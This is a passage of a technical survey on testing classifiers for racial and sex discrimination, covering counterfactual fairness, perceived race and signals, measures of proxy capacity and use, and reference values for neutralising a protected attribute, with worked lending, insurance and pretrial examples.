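Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that perhaps only the first view fits counterfactual fairness, which would commit the method's users to a theory that most of them reject. This conclusion is too quick, because a constructivist can also ask how the lender would have treated Nora if her society had classified her differently. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe the counterfactual Nora as the same in every respect except race, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition changes everything that race influences. They make a stronger objection when they ask how anyone knows which of Nora's properties race influences.

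Kasirzadeh and Smart also worry that similarity between possible worlds is vague. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, yet a world in which the button failed would be far more like ours. It is just as unclear whether a non-Latina Nora keeps her surname and her neighbourhood in the most similar world. A structural causal model removes this vagueness by specifying what changes and what stays the same, but those choices still reflect the modeller's view of society. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want designers to state which theory of race they are using, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

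### Race as shorthand, and race as a bundle

Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible although nobody could perform them all together. For example, randomising the names on job applications intervenes on one aspect of race, which they call "race perception".

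The shorthand is harmless if someone can spell it out. Suppose a classifier gives otherwise identical résumés the following chances of an interview. Howard is a historically Black university.

| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 60% | 54% |
| Howard | 50% | 38% |

From a starting point of the white-sounding name and Harvard, changing the name lowers the chance by 6 points, changing the university lowers it by 10, and changing both lowers it by 22. "Changing race" could mean any of these three interventions, so readers can't interpret a reported "effect of race" without knowing which one the tester made.

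Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that researchers treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experiment can change. On this view, the 6 points are the effect of changing one stick, the name. Weinberger objects that this does not explain how the tester chooses the new name. Replacing Emily with Anne also changes the name, but it would not test for racial discrimination. The tester needs a name that conveys different information about race, which in his view makes the name a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

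### The decision-maker's perception of race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggested in 2011 that experimenters should change the decision-maker's perception of race. As Weinberger describes it, the intervention happens when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race, so nobody has to imagine the applicant living a different life. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* similarly lists changing the race stated on a job application, or assigned to a fictitious patient whom a clinician assesses, among the better-defined interventions.

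But perception cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. Past discrimination may have affected an applicant's qualifications, and a current employer's perception of the applicant cannot explain that effect. Weinberger adds that an outsider can detect discrimination from callback rates without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's race.

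Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that changing perceived race is not a simple intervention either. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. People see a witch casting a spell if the woman has a pointed hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. Her movements are identical in both cases, so the hat and warts change what people think she is doing as well as who they think she is. Likewise, studies cited in the paper found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about people's social class and criminal records, so perceived race affects how a decision-maker reads the rest of a file.

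Whether two people are "otherwise identical" depends on whether we compare their records or their conduct. Suppose police arrest Black people twice as often as white people for the same conduct, and two files each show two arrests. On average, the white person engaged in that conduct twice as often. A prosecutor who charges both people treats their equal records equally, despite the difference in conduct. Changing only the race on the file would reveal no effect. A causal model of arrests would instead compare a Black person who has two arrests with a white version of that person who has one.

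Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to say which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and why. They do not claim that testing for discrimination is impossible or misguided. Their demand is reasonable, and it applies to classifiers too. Someone testing a classifier can know exactly which inputs changed, which is rarely possible with a human prosecutor. But a tester who holds the arrest count fixed still assumes that people with equal counts deserve equal predictions.

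### Changing signals of race

Weinberger defends experiments that change a signal of race rather than race itself. He uses Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Kohler-Hausmann points out that people make way for a Royal rather than for a cape. Weinberger agrees, but says that putting the cape on a commoner is still a good way to test whether people treat Royals differently.

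In his scheme, a category C has a signal S, which may affect an outcome Y. The experimenter changes S from the value it would normally have under one category to its normal value under another. Ordinary interventions ignore what normally causes a variable, but this one uses the normal link between C and S to choose the values of S. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan followed this approach when they sent employers fictitious résumés with different names. They chose the names using birth records and a survey, and rejected Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not identify them as Black names, although the records showed that they were disproportionately African American. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

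Weinberger thinks race can be socially constructed and still be distinct from its signals, in the same way as a painting's authenticity. Buyers pay more for an authentic painting than for a near-perfect forgery, and this difference in value is a social construct. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect of authenticity, but an experimenter can describe the same painting as one or the other and compare the offers. The description can affect the offers, but it is only a signal of authenticity and doesn't make the painting authentic.

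An experimenter can also block a signal without replacing it. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

The method works less well when race or sex affects how people interpret nearly everything a person does. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently on a man, so this reaction does not show that sexism had no effect on the real debate. If the tester also changes the smile, it is hard to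 say what else should change. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals is open-ended, the question no longer has a clear causal answer. He also accepts that his method cannot separate race from class, because choosing the signals already assumes a way to distinguish them.

### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger's defence relies on too narrow a view of race. To keep race separate from its signals, he has to treat names, universities and social position as signals of race rather than parts of it. Race then consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

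Their alternative uses two causal models at different levels of detail. For example, suppose a bird pecks at anything red. A detailed model lists crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one lists only red and blue. An object can't change from red to blue without changing shade, but this is not a problem if colour and shade never appear in the same model. The simple model is accurate if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. They treat race as a simple description of many detailed features, which may include names, education and social position. Changing race then means changing those features so that the person falls into another racial category.

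This answers the objection about modularity, because each model can be modular even though the two are linked. But it does not guarantee that race is a useful summary. In the résumé example, the three changes lowered the chance of an interview by 6, 10 and 22 points, so the changes are not causally consistent. The tester could average the effects, but would have to justify the weights. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but say it is an open and largely empirical question whether race meets even that standard across many settings.

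They also separate two questions that critics of causal tests tend to treat as one. The first is whether a person would have fared better as a member of another race, given what race currently means. The second is whether that person would have fared better if race itself meant something different. Editing an input can help answer the first question. The second is closer to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann care about, and answering it requires a theory of how society would change.

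### What a tester gains and loses by changing a proxy

Changing a proxy is a well-defined intervention. A tester who replaces only the name in an applicant's file can say exactly what changed, and anyone can repeat the test. The tester doesn't have to settle what race is or work out how the applicant's life would have differed had they been of another race. The critics' objections then apply mainly to the conclusions the tester draws about race.

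A positive result shows that the classifier responds to that signal. To call this reliance on race, the tester must also show that the signal affects the prediction because of what it conveys about race. If a Black-sounding name also suggests a lower social class, class may account for some of the 6 points. Mossé and colleagues add that the test must compare people who deserve similar treatment. A résumé that is common among people called Greg may be rare among people called Jamal, so the test may compare a typical group with an unusual one. They do not think this always invalidates the test, because someone may reasonably hold that Black and white graduates of the same mostly white school deserve the same opportunities.

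A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. A classifier that ignored names but took 10 points off every Howard graduate would pass a test that changed only the name. Changing the university as well would reveal the penalty, but some other input could still carry information about race. Mossé and colleagues say that evidence of no effect would have to cover every morally relevant comparison. It would also have to cover every stage of the decision, since a test of callbacks cannot detect discrimination at the interview.

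A proxy test can also find an effect where changing race would have none. In the race version of the car insurance example, one driver has A = 1 and X = 1.5, where X is the taste for red cars. Lowering X to 0.5 while leaving A alone changes the prediction X − A from 0.5 to −0.5. Changing the driver's race would also lower A to 0, so the prediction would stay at 0.5. The proxy test correctly shows that the prediction depends on the driver's taste in cars, but it misses the correction for race that cancels this dependence when race changes.

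## Choosing a proxy and measuring its effect on predictions

"Zip code is a proxy for race" can mean that zip codes reveal people's race, or that a lender's model uses zip codes in place of race. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveys how researchers use the term and calls the first meaning capacity and the second proxy use. A tester who plans to change a proxy needs to distinguish the two and also ask whether the use is objectionable, because a classifier may ignore a feature that reveals race, or use it for a good reason.

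### Whether a feature carries information about the attribute

Almost every feature carries some information about race or sex, so a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy is a matter of degree. It also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with a protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. An auditor should therefore measure capacity among the people the classifier will be used on.

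How much a proxy reveals about the protected attribute also depends on the classifier's other inputs. In an example from *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022), men and women are equally likely to own a pet, but pet ownership goes with a high salary only among men. Suppose that half of each sex earns a high salary, that every high-earning man and no other man has a pet, and that half of women have a pet whatever they earn. Pet ownership alone then reveals nothing about sex, but a high earner without a pet must be a woman.

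A measure that averages over all of a feature's values can be low even when some of those values strongly indicate the protected attribute. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) calculated mutual information in American census data on 48,842 people, using a scale from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. A person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271 with sex, although all but one of the 19,716 husbands were men and all but three of the 2,331 wives were women. The score was low because other categories, such as "own child", contained many people of both sexes.

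Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for a feature's most revealing values instead. For any range of values, the strength of the evidence is the Bayes factor:

B = (share of the group in that range) / (share of everyone else in that range)

The test flags a feature if B reaches a chosen threshold in any range. For the category "wife", B is about 1,560. A simpler rule would flag any range in which 95% of people belong to the group, but it would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%. Narrow ranges can pick up patterns that involve few people, but they also produce more false alarms. In the census data, everyone born in Laos was in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but that was only 23 people.

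Kilbertus and colleagues count a feature as a proxy only if it is a descendant of the protected attribute in the causal graph. Chockler and Halpern object that the religion of an applicant's parents is a good proxy for the applicant's own religion, even though the parents' religion influences the applicant's and not the reverse. They are right, at least for testing, because a tester can change the parents' religion on a form without knowing the direction of influence. The direction matters only for predicting what would happen if the applicant's own religion changed.

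### Why decoding race from a model does not show that the model uses it

A neural network's internal features can also carry information about a protected attribute. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can recognise patients' race from chest X-rays. They could also predict race from the internal features of a network trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks might use race when making a diagnosis.

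Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, checked whether this kind of evidence supports that conclusion.

1. Train a network to detect disease in chest X-rays.
2. Freeze all of it except the last layer, which turns the internal features into predictions.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, and train the new layer to predict race.

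They ran the test on this network and on three others for comparison. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the new layer scores a random member of a racial group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the frozen network learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
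| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet a new last layer could predict race from its features almost as well as from those of the disease detectors. X-rays contain information about race, many kinds of network preserve it in their features, and the new last layer learns to extract it. The original last layer may not use it at all. For example, suppose a network has two independent internal features, F₁ and F₂, with the same normal distribution. If race depends only on F₁ − F₂ and the disease score is F₁ + F₂, a new layer could decode race perfectly, although the disease score contains no information about it.

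Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their disease detector used race, but they could not rule it out. After they balanced the test set for race, age and disease rates, the detector still found only 72% of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients.

Decoding can still be a useful warning sign. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks on chest X-rays and found that those with more decodable demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to identify healthy patients, and 0.71 for race when it was to detect effusion. But a choice made during training could have increased both the decodable information and the gaps. Yang and colleagues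 also note that a model need not use the demographic information it encodes. Testing whether a particular model uses it requires changing that information and checking whether the predictions change.

### Finding a proxy inside a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks for proxy use in the steps of a model's calculation. Its example is a bank that decides whom to offer a loan. In a simplified version, applicants come in equal numbers from four neighbourhoods. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, everyone in B1 and B2 is Black, and half the applicants in each neighbourhood are keen to borrow.

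| Rule | Who gets an offer | White applicants offered loans | Black applicants offered loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redlining | Everyone in W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed | Everyone in W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% |
| Masked | Keen applicants in W1 and W2, reluctant ones in B1 and B2 | 50% | 50% |

The masked rule equalises offers by making them to Black applicants who are unlikely to accept, so it and the harmless mixed rule can't be told apart by their offer rates. Giving applicants a random neighbourhood doesn't distinguish the rules either, because it reverses half of the decisions under all three. The rules differ in what they calculate. The redlining and masked rules check whether the applicant lives in W1 or W2, which here is the same as checking race, while the mixed rule checks for W1 or B1, which has nothing to do with race.

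Datta and colleagues therefore say that a model has proxy use if some step in its calculation is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output. If S is the result of the step, the association is

1 − (H(S | A) + H(A | S)) / H(S, A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This equals 1 if S and A each determine the other, and 0 if they are independent. To measure influence, they replace the step's result with that of another randomly chosen person, leave the rest of the calculation alone, and find how often the output changes. The check for W1 or W2 in the masked rule has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. The check in the mixed rule has the same influence but an association of 0.

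The measure of association has to count how well each variable predicts the other. A model's inputs taken together nearly always reveal the protected attribute, so a one-way measure would flag almost every model. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a user's sex can be inferred from their locker number, but their locker number can't be inferred from their sex. If each room has 50 lockers, the locker number scores about 0.15 and the choice of room scores 1.

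This method needs access to the model's code, and it can classify two programs differently even if they always give the same output. Datta and colleagues prove that any definition that meets a few reasonable requirements must have some dependence on the code. For example, let A be 0 or 1, let U be a fair coin toss, and let V be 1 if U and A differ and 0 otherwise. A model that compares U with A to compute its output clearly uses A. Anyone who knows U and V can work out A, so a model that first reconstructs A from them and then does the same comparison should count as using a proxy. But its output always equals V, which is independent of A, and a model that simply returned V would give the same output without appearing to use a proxy.

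### Changing a proxy in the file and in the world

Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by what happens when someone intervenes on the proxy. A score R shows no proxy discrimination based on P if, for all values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

so setting the proxy to any value gives the same distribution of scores.

To see how this works, suppose a lender uses a rating P of how well banks serve the applicant's neighbourhood and a measure X of credit history:

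P = A + N_P
X = A + 0.5P + N_X
R = cP + 2X

The protected attribute A affects both where people live and their credit history. Living in a well-served neighbourhood also improves credit history. N_P and N_X stand for all other influences and are independent of A and of each other. The lender chooses c, and can use Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure to remove proxy discrimination.

1. Intervene on the proxy. P becomes p, and X becomes A + 0.5p + N_X.
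2. Substitute these into the score: R = (c + 1)p + 2A + 2N_X.
3. Require that p have no effect, which gives c = −1.
4. Fit the score to the data under this constraint. Here the score must be a multiple of X − 0.5P, and the lender picks the multiple that best predicts repayment.

A tester could measure three different effects. An input-level test raises P by 1 in an applicant's file and leaves X unchanged, which changes the score by c. A system-level test measures how the score would change if the applicant had really lived in a neighbourhood rated 1 point higher. X would then also be 0.5 higher, so the score would change by c + 1. The third effect is that of raising A by 1, which would raise P by 1 and X by 1.5, and change the score by c + 3.

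| Score | P changes in the file only | P changes and X responds | A changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X (c = 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2X − P (c = −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2X − 2P (c = −2) | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2X − 3P (c = −3) | −3 | −2 | 0 |

When c = 0, the lender ignores the neighbourhood rating and passes the input-level test, but living in a badly served neighbourhood still lowers people's scores through their credit history. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is enough if it doesn't influence the other features, but here it influences X. When c = −1, the lender passes the system-level test but fails the input-level one, and the score still depends on A, which affects credit history directly. Setting c = −3 removes that dependence, but then moving to a better-served neighbourhood lowers an applicant's score by 2. No non-constant score built only from P and X can remove both the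 neighbourhood's effect and the dependence on A. If the lender may also use A, the score 2X − P − 2A removes both.

Weerts and colleagues describe a model for selecting software engineers that gives a lot of weight to programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the degree subject on an applicant's résumé barely affects her score. But if she had actually studied computer science, she would have more programming experience and therefore a higher score.

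The input-level test is right for finding out what a classifier does with a given file, and it requires only access to the classifier. The system-level test is better for finding out whether living in a particular place causes people to be denied loans, but it requires a causal model of how the proxy affects the other inputs. A tester who reports "the effect of the proxy" should say which test measured it.

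### Conditioning on a proxy is different from changing it

The lender needs to know the effect of P on X, which is 0.5, but regressing X on P overestimates it by including some of A's effect on X. Suppose A and N_P have the same variance. People whose P is 1 point higher then have an A that is 0.5 higher on average, so their X is higher by 0.5 because of P and by another 0.5 because of A. The regression gives a slope of 1, twice the real effect.

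A lender who trusted this slope would use X − P instead of X − 0.5P. Doubling X − P gives the score with c = −2, which penalises people for living in better-served neighbourhoods. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against using the slope this way. In this graph, it works only if A does not influence P or does not influence X directly. If the lender records A, including it in the regression gives the correct 0.5 here. In real data, other common causes of P and X could still bias the estimate.

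### How the choice of proxy affects the result

The criterion of Kilbertus and colleagues compares whole populations, so effects on different people can cancel out. If the proxy is whether a neighbourhood is white or Black, the masked loan rule passes this criterion because half of applicants would get an offer in either type of neighbourhood. The rule fails a stricter version, also given by Kilbertus and colleagues, that compares people with the same other features, because keen applicants get offers only in white neighbourhoods. For a classifier that uses only P and X, the stricter version amounts to the input-level test, so the lender with c = −1 fails it too.

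A proxy that is too detailed causes the opposite problem. If the proxy is the exact neighbourhood, the mixed rule counts as proxy discrimination, because everyone in W1 gets an offer and nobody in W2 does. Both neighbourhoods are white, so this difference has nothing to do with race. A tester should choose a proxy that carries information about the protected attribute and as little else as possible, then check the results separately for different kinds of applicant.

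### Sets of weak proxies

Testing one proxy at a time can miss a classifier's reliance on many weak ones. As the first section explained, 100 independent features that each differ between groups by a fifth of a standard deviation can together identify a person's group 84% of the time. Sharma's test would be unlikely to flag any of them, because even among the top 5% of values, the Bayes factor for one feature is only about 1.5. If a classifier adds the features together, changing one by the average difference between the groups moves the score by 0.02 within-group standard deviations, while changing all 100 this way moves it by 2.

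The tester can instead treat a set of features as one proxy and change them together. To measure how much the set reveals, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the features, removes the feature most correlated with the attribute, and repeats both steps until the classifier does no better than chance. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for this as the one being tested, so that it can find the same combinations of features. Their example is a school that used to admit only boys. Attendance may reveal little about sex once many women have graduated, but attendance combined with age can reveal it exactly.

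Searching for such combinations is difficult. Chockler and Halpern would have a regulator check every subset of the inputs, but 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, and some will by chance seem to reveal race. Datta and colleagues' search can find a proxy spread across several terms of a sum but can miss many separate weak steps whose combined influence is large.

The proxy can also be a prediction of each person's protected attribute, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score can be independent of the best guess of an attribute and still depend on the attribute itself. Suppose four neighbourhoods of equal size are 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% Black, and all other residents are white. The best guess based on neighbourhood alone is that everyone in the first two is Black and everyone in the other two is white. A lender that approves everyone in the 60% and 10% neighbourhoods,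 and no one else, approves half of each predicted group, but 35% of Black applicants and 65% of white applicants.

### When using a proxy is objectionable

A proxy with strong capacity and clear use is not necessarily objectionable. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is associated with race. A classifier that predicts sickle-cell anaemia should use it. Datta and colleagues have people review each proxy use that the search finds and decide whether, for instance, business necessity excuses it.

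Weerts and colleagues discuss a narrower definition from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who call something proxy discrimination only if the feature is useful *because* of its link to the protected attribute. For example, an insurer might use membership of a support group for Huntington's disease because it reveals the mutation that causes the disease. By contrast, an employer might judge qualifications from the vocabulary in an application letter, which could be associated with religion only because education affects both. Prince and Schwarcz would treat this as a different kind of indirect discrimination.

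Chockler and Halpern describe what a regulator would have to check before approving a bank's system. The regulator first decides which inputs to allow despite their link to a protected attribute, much as a user chooses resolving variables, and then makes four checks.

1. **How the bank computes its inputs.** When converting salaries to a single currency, a bank could set the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women.
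2. **Whether there are undeclared inputs.** The regulator can rerun past applications and see whether the system gives the same decisions.
3. **Whether the other inputs reveal the protected attribute.** They should add almost nothing to what the allowed inputs already reveal.
4. **Whether the attribute changes the decision.** The regulator changes the attribute in the bank's data, keeps the allowed inputs fixed, and sees whether the decision stays the same.

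The third check is about capacity, so a bank could fail it because of an input that its classifier ignores. This is strict, but the fourth check alone would miss some proxies. Suppose a bank learns from an applicant's social media posts which religious holidays they celebrate. Changing the applicant's recorded religion does not change the posts, so the decision stays the same even if it depends on them.

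How European Union law treats a classifier also depends on the kind of proxy it uses. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute, which an organisation generally cannot justify. Indirect discrimination means putting a group at a disadvantage through an apparently neutral rule, which an organisation can sometimes justify. Weerts and colleagues argue that a classifier discriminates directly if a proxy "inextricably linked" to the attribute significantly influences the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted such a link between pregnancy and sex, but not between country of birth and ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring more than a statistical association, although the courts have never said so explicitly. It is also unclear how complicated a combination of features the courts would accept as a proxy.

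American rules on proxies leave much of the measurement to companies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not "serve as a proxy for any protected classes" in a way that may result in unfair or unlawful discrimination. The paper suggests fitting the pricing model with and without the protected attribute and treating a shift in a feature's coefficient as evidence that the feature is a proxy. Sharma cites earlier research in which lending practitioners complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics.

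One version of the coefficient test, described by Tschantz, can miss a proxy. It checks whether adding race to the regression lowers the coefficient on a feature, because a model that can use race directly should put less weight on a proxy for it. In the race version of the car insurance example, adding race raises the coefficient on taste in red cars from 0.8 to 1. The test would therefore not flag taste in red cars, even though a driver's race changes the prediction of the regression that omits race by 0.8.

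## Choosing the reference value that replaces the proxy

A tester can measure how much a classifier relies on a proxy by replacing a person's proxy value with a reference value and comparing the predictions before and after. The difference between the predictions depends on the reference value, so changing that value can make the same classifier appear to penalise one group instead of favouring the other.

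### Three ways to measure the change

Let f(x, p) be the predicted probability for a person with proxy value p and other inputs x, and let r be the reference value. The signed effect of the person's own proxy value is

f(x, p) − f(x, r)

which is positive if that value raises the prediction. The absolute effect drops the sign:

|f(x, p) − f(x, r)|

In the label-change version, a person counts only if f(x, p) and f(x, r) fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The tester then averages over people. Here are four loan applicants, with a threshold of 50% and effects in percentage points.

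| Neighbourhood | Prediction with own value | Prediction with reference | Signed | Absolute | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 40% | +30 | 30 | Yes |
| White | 90% | 80% | +10 | 10 | No |
| Black | 30% | 60% | −30 | 30 | Yes |
| Black | 20% | 30% | −10 | 10 | No |
| Average | | | 0 | 20 | 50% |

The signed effects cancel even though everyone's prediction changes. Averaging within each type of neighbourhood gives +20 and −20, so a tester should report signed effects by group. Effects can also cancel within a group, as under the masked loan rule from the previous section.

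Absolute effects cannot cancel out when averaged, but they do not show which group gains, and any randomness in the predictions pushes them above zero. *Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features* (Zhang, Sang and Wang, 2023) uses an absolute effect, the average absolute difference between the predictions for a face with a male proxy value and with a female one.

### Reference values and the questions they answer

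Suppose two groups are the same size, the proxy is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1, and all other inputs are the same for everyone. The classifier's log-odds (its logit) equal four times the proxy, so they are 0 for group 0 and 4 for group 1. The predicted probabilities are 50% and 98.2%.

| Reference | Prediction after replacement | Signed effect, group 0 | Signed effect, group 1 |
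|---|---|---|---|
| The other group's value | 98.2% for group 0, 50% for group 1 | −48.2 | +48.2 |
| Average of the predictions at both values | 74.1% | −24.1 | +24.1 |
| Mean proxy value, 0.5 | 88.1% | −38.1 | +10.1 |
| Group 1's value for everyone | 98.2% | −48.2 | 0 |
| Zero | 50% | 0 | +48.2 |
| A random anchor, here −1 | 1.8% | +48.2 | +96.4 |

Replacing a person's proxy value with **the other group's value** shows how the prediction would change if the proxy signaled membership in the other group. If there are more than two groups, the tester also has to specify which group to use, and if the proxy varies within groups, which of that group's values.

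**An average over all values** compares the person's own value with one drawn at random from the population. The tester computes a prediction for every possible value and weights each prediction by how common that value is.

Replacing the proxy with **the population mean** compares the person's own value with an average one. Zhang and colleagues use a vector of 0.5s as the reference in a face classifier, and some tests of language models use the midpoint between two groups' representations. But the average may be a value that no one has. A decision tree that splits a 0/1 variable at 0.5 must send a mean of 0.5 to one side, so it treats the population average as a member of one group.

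**Giving everyone one group's value** shows how the classifier would treat people if they all carried that group's signal. This makes sense if the tester thinks the classifier treats that group correctly. The measured effect on that group is zero by construction, so any favouritism towards it appears only as a penalty on everyone else.

Zero has no fixed meaning as a reference value. In the table it is group 0's value, but if the groups had the values −1 and 1, it would be the midpoint. For a standardised feature, it is the population mean. Inside a neural network, it may not correspond to any real input.

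**A random anchor** is an arbitrary value, not a draw from the population. Zhang and colleagues use one during training to make their classifier depend more on an artificial proxy. An arbitrary anchor is a poor basis for measurement because the measured effect depends on the value chosen. With an anchor of 0.3 instead of −1, the effect in group 1 would be 21.3 points instead of 96.4.

### Averaging predictions and predicting at the average

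With a threshold of 80%, the second and third rows of the table lead to opposite decisions, even though they look like two versions of the same idea. The mean prediction is 0.741, so everyone in group 1 loses the positive label. The prediction at the mean is 0.881, so everyone in group 0 gains the label.

The gap arises because probabilities flatten out near 100%. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while raising them from 2 to 4 adds only 10. The two calculations always agree in a model whose predictions are linear in the proxy, and they agree here if the log-odds are −2 and 2. They also nearly agree if the classifier barely uses the proxy. For example, they differ by 0.05 points when the log-odds are 0 and 0.4. Predicting at the mean is therefore a safe shortcut mainly when the classifier relies little on the proxy.

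Zhang and colleagues derive the average over proxy values as the result of an intervention, then use the prediction at the mean instead to save computation. In the example, this shortcut amounts to taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each label and normalizing. The square root of 0.5 × 0.982 is 0.701, the same calculation for the negative label gives 0.095, and 0.701/(0.701 + 0.095) is 0.881. When a proxy has two values, the exact average takes only two predictions per person, so a tester has little reason to approximate it.

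### Training with the attribute, then neutralising it

Developers use the same replacement to build classifiers, but they usually replace the value of the protected attribute itself. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method to eliminate proxy effects without banning contentious inputs such as zip codes. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied this method to pretrial release in two steps.

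1. Estimate the model with race and all the other inputs.
2. Make each prediction with the population's average value of race in place of the person's own.

They illustrate it with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black and half white. Criminal records are more common among the Black defendants (80%, against 30%). A regression that predicts failure to appear in court gives

with race: 0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × Black
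without race: 0.111 + 0.707 × record

When race is left out of the regression, the weight on a record rises because having a record also helps predict race. Of the defendants with a record, 73% are Black, compared with 22% of those without one. The difference is 0.505, and multiplying it by race's weight of 0.330 gives about 0.167, which accounts for the increase. When race is included, it has its own weight, so the weight on a record no longer includes part of race's. Step 2 then removes race's weight from the differences between people.

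| Predictor | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own race | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 32% | 67% |
| Race set to its average | 37% | 64% |
| Model fitted to white defendants only | 20% | 53% |

The last row is Yang and Dobbie's version of using one group's value for everyone. They suggest that weights learned from white defendants' data may be more trustworthy because biased policing may have distorted that data less. But the model still applies those weights to Black defendants' own records, which biased policing may have inflated.

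Yang and Dobbie also tested both methods on 264,379 men released before trial in New York City. Including race changed the weights only slightly. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk of failing to appear by 6.4 points instead of 7.2. Setting race to its average led to the release of a larger share of Black defendants than leaving race out, with almost no loss of accuracy. With half of defendants released, 8.40% would fail to appear, compared with 8.38%.

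Legal scholars disagree about whether American law permits using race in the estimation step. Yang and Dobbie argue that it should, because race is used there only to make the predictions neutral. Prince and Schwarcz propose, among other remedies, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

Talia Gillis objects that a lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little, may keep race in one training sample and drop it in another. If the model drops race, step 2 has nothing to neutralise. Yang and Dobbie reply that, before training, developers can subtract the part of each input that race predicts. That is a bigger change than they suggest. The same record would count as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a Black defendant and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a white defendant. With the weight of 0.541, the white defendant would score 27 points higher, and the court would need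 to know each defendant's race to calculate the score.

### Discrimination-free insurance prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, average the predictions instead of the attribute, which works with any kind of model. If f(x, a) is the expected cost of a customer with features x and attribute a, leaving the attribute out gives the price

Σₐ f(x, a) P(A = a | x)

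whereas their discrimination-free price is

Σₐ f(x, a) P*(A = a)

The reference distribution P* is the same for every customer, so the features are no longer used to infer the attribute. In a made-up health insurance example, women are 45% of customers but 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The table gives expected claims per customer.

| | Women | Men | Gender left out | Averaged over gender |
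|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

When a model leaves out gender, smoking is associated with higher claims partly because most smokers are women, who claim more. Averaging over gender with the same 45% weight for everyone reduces the difference between smokers and non-smokers from 0.053 to 0.016.

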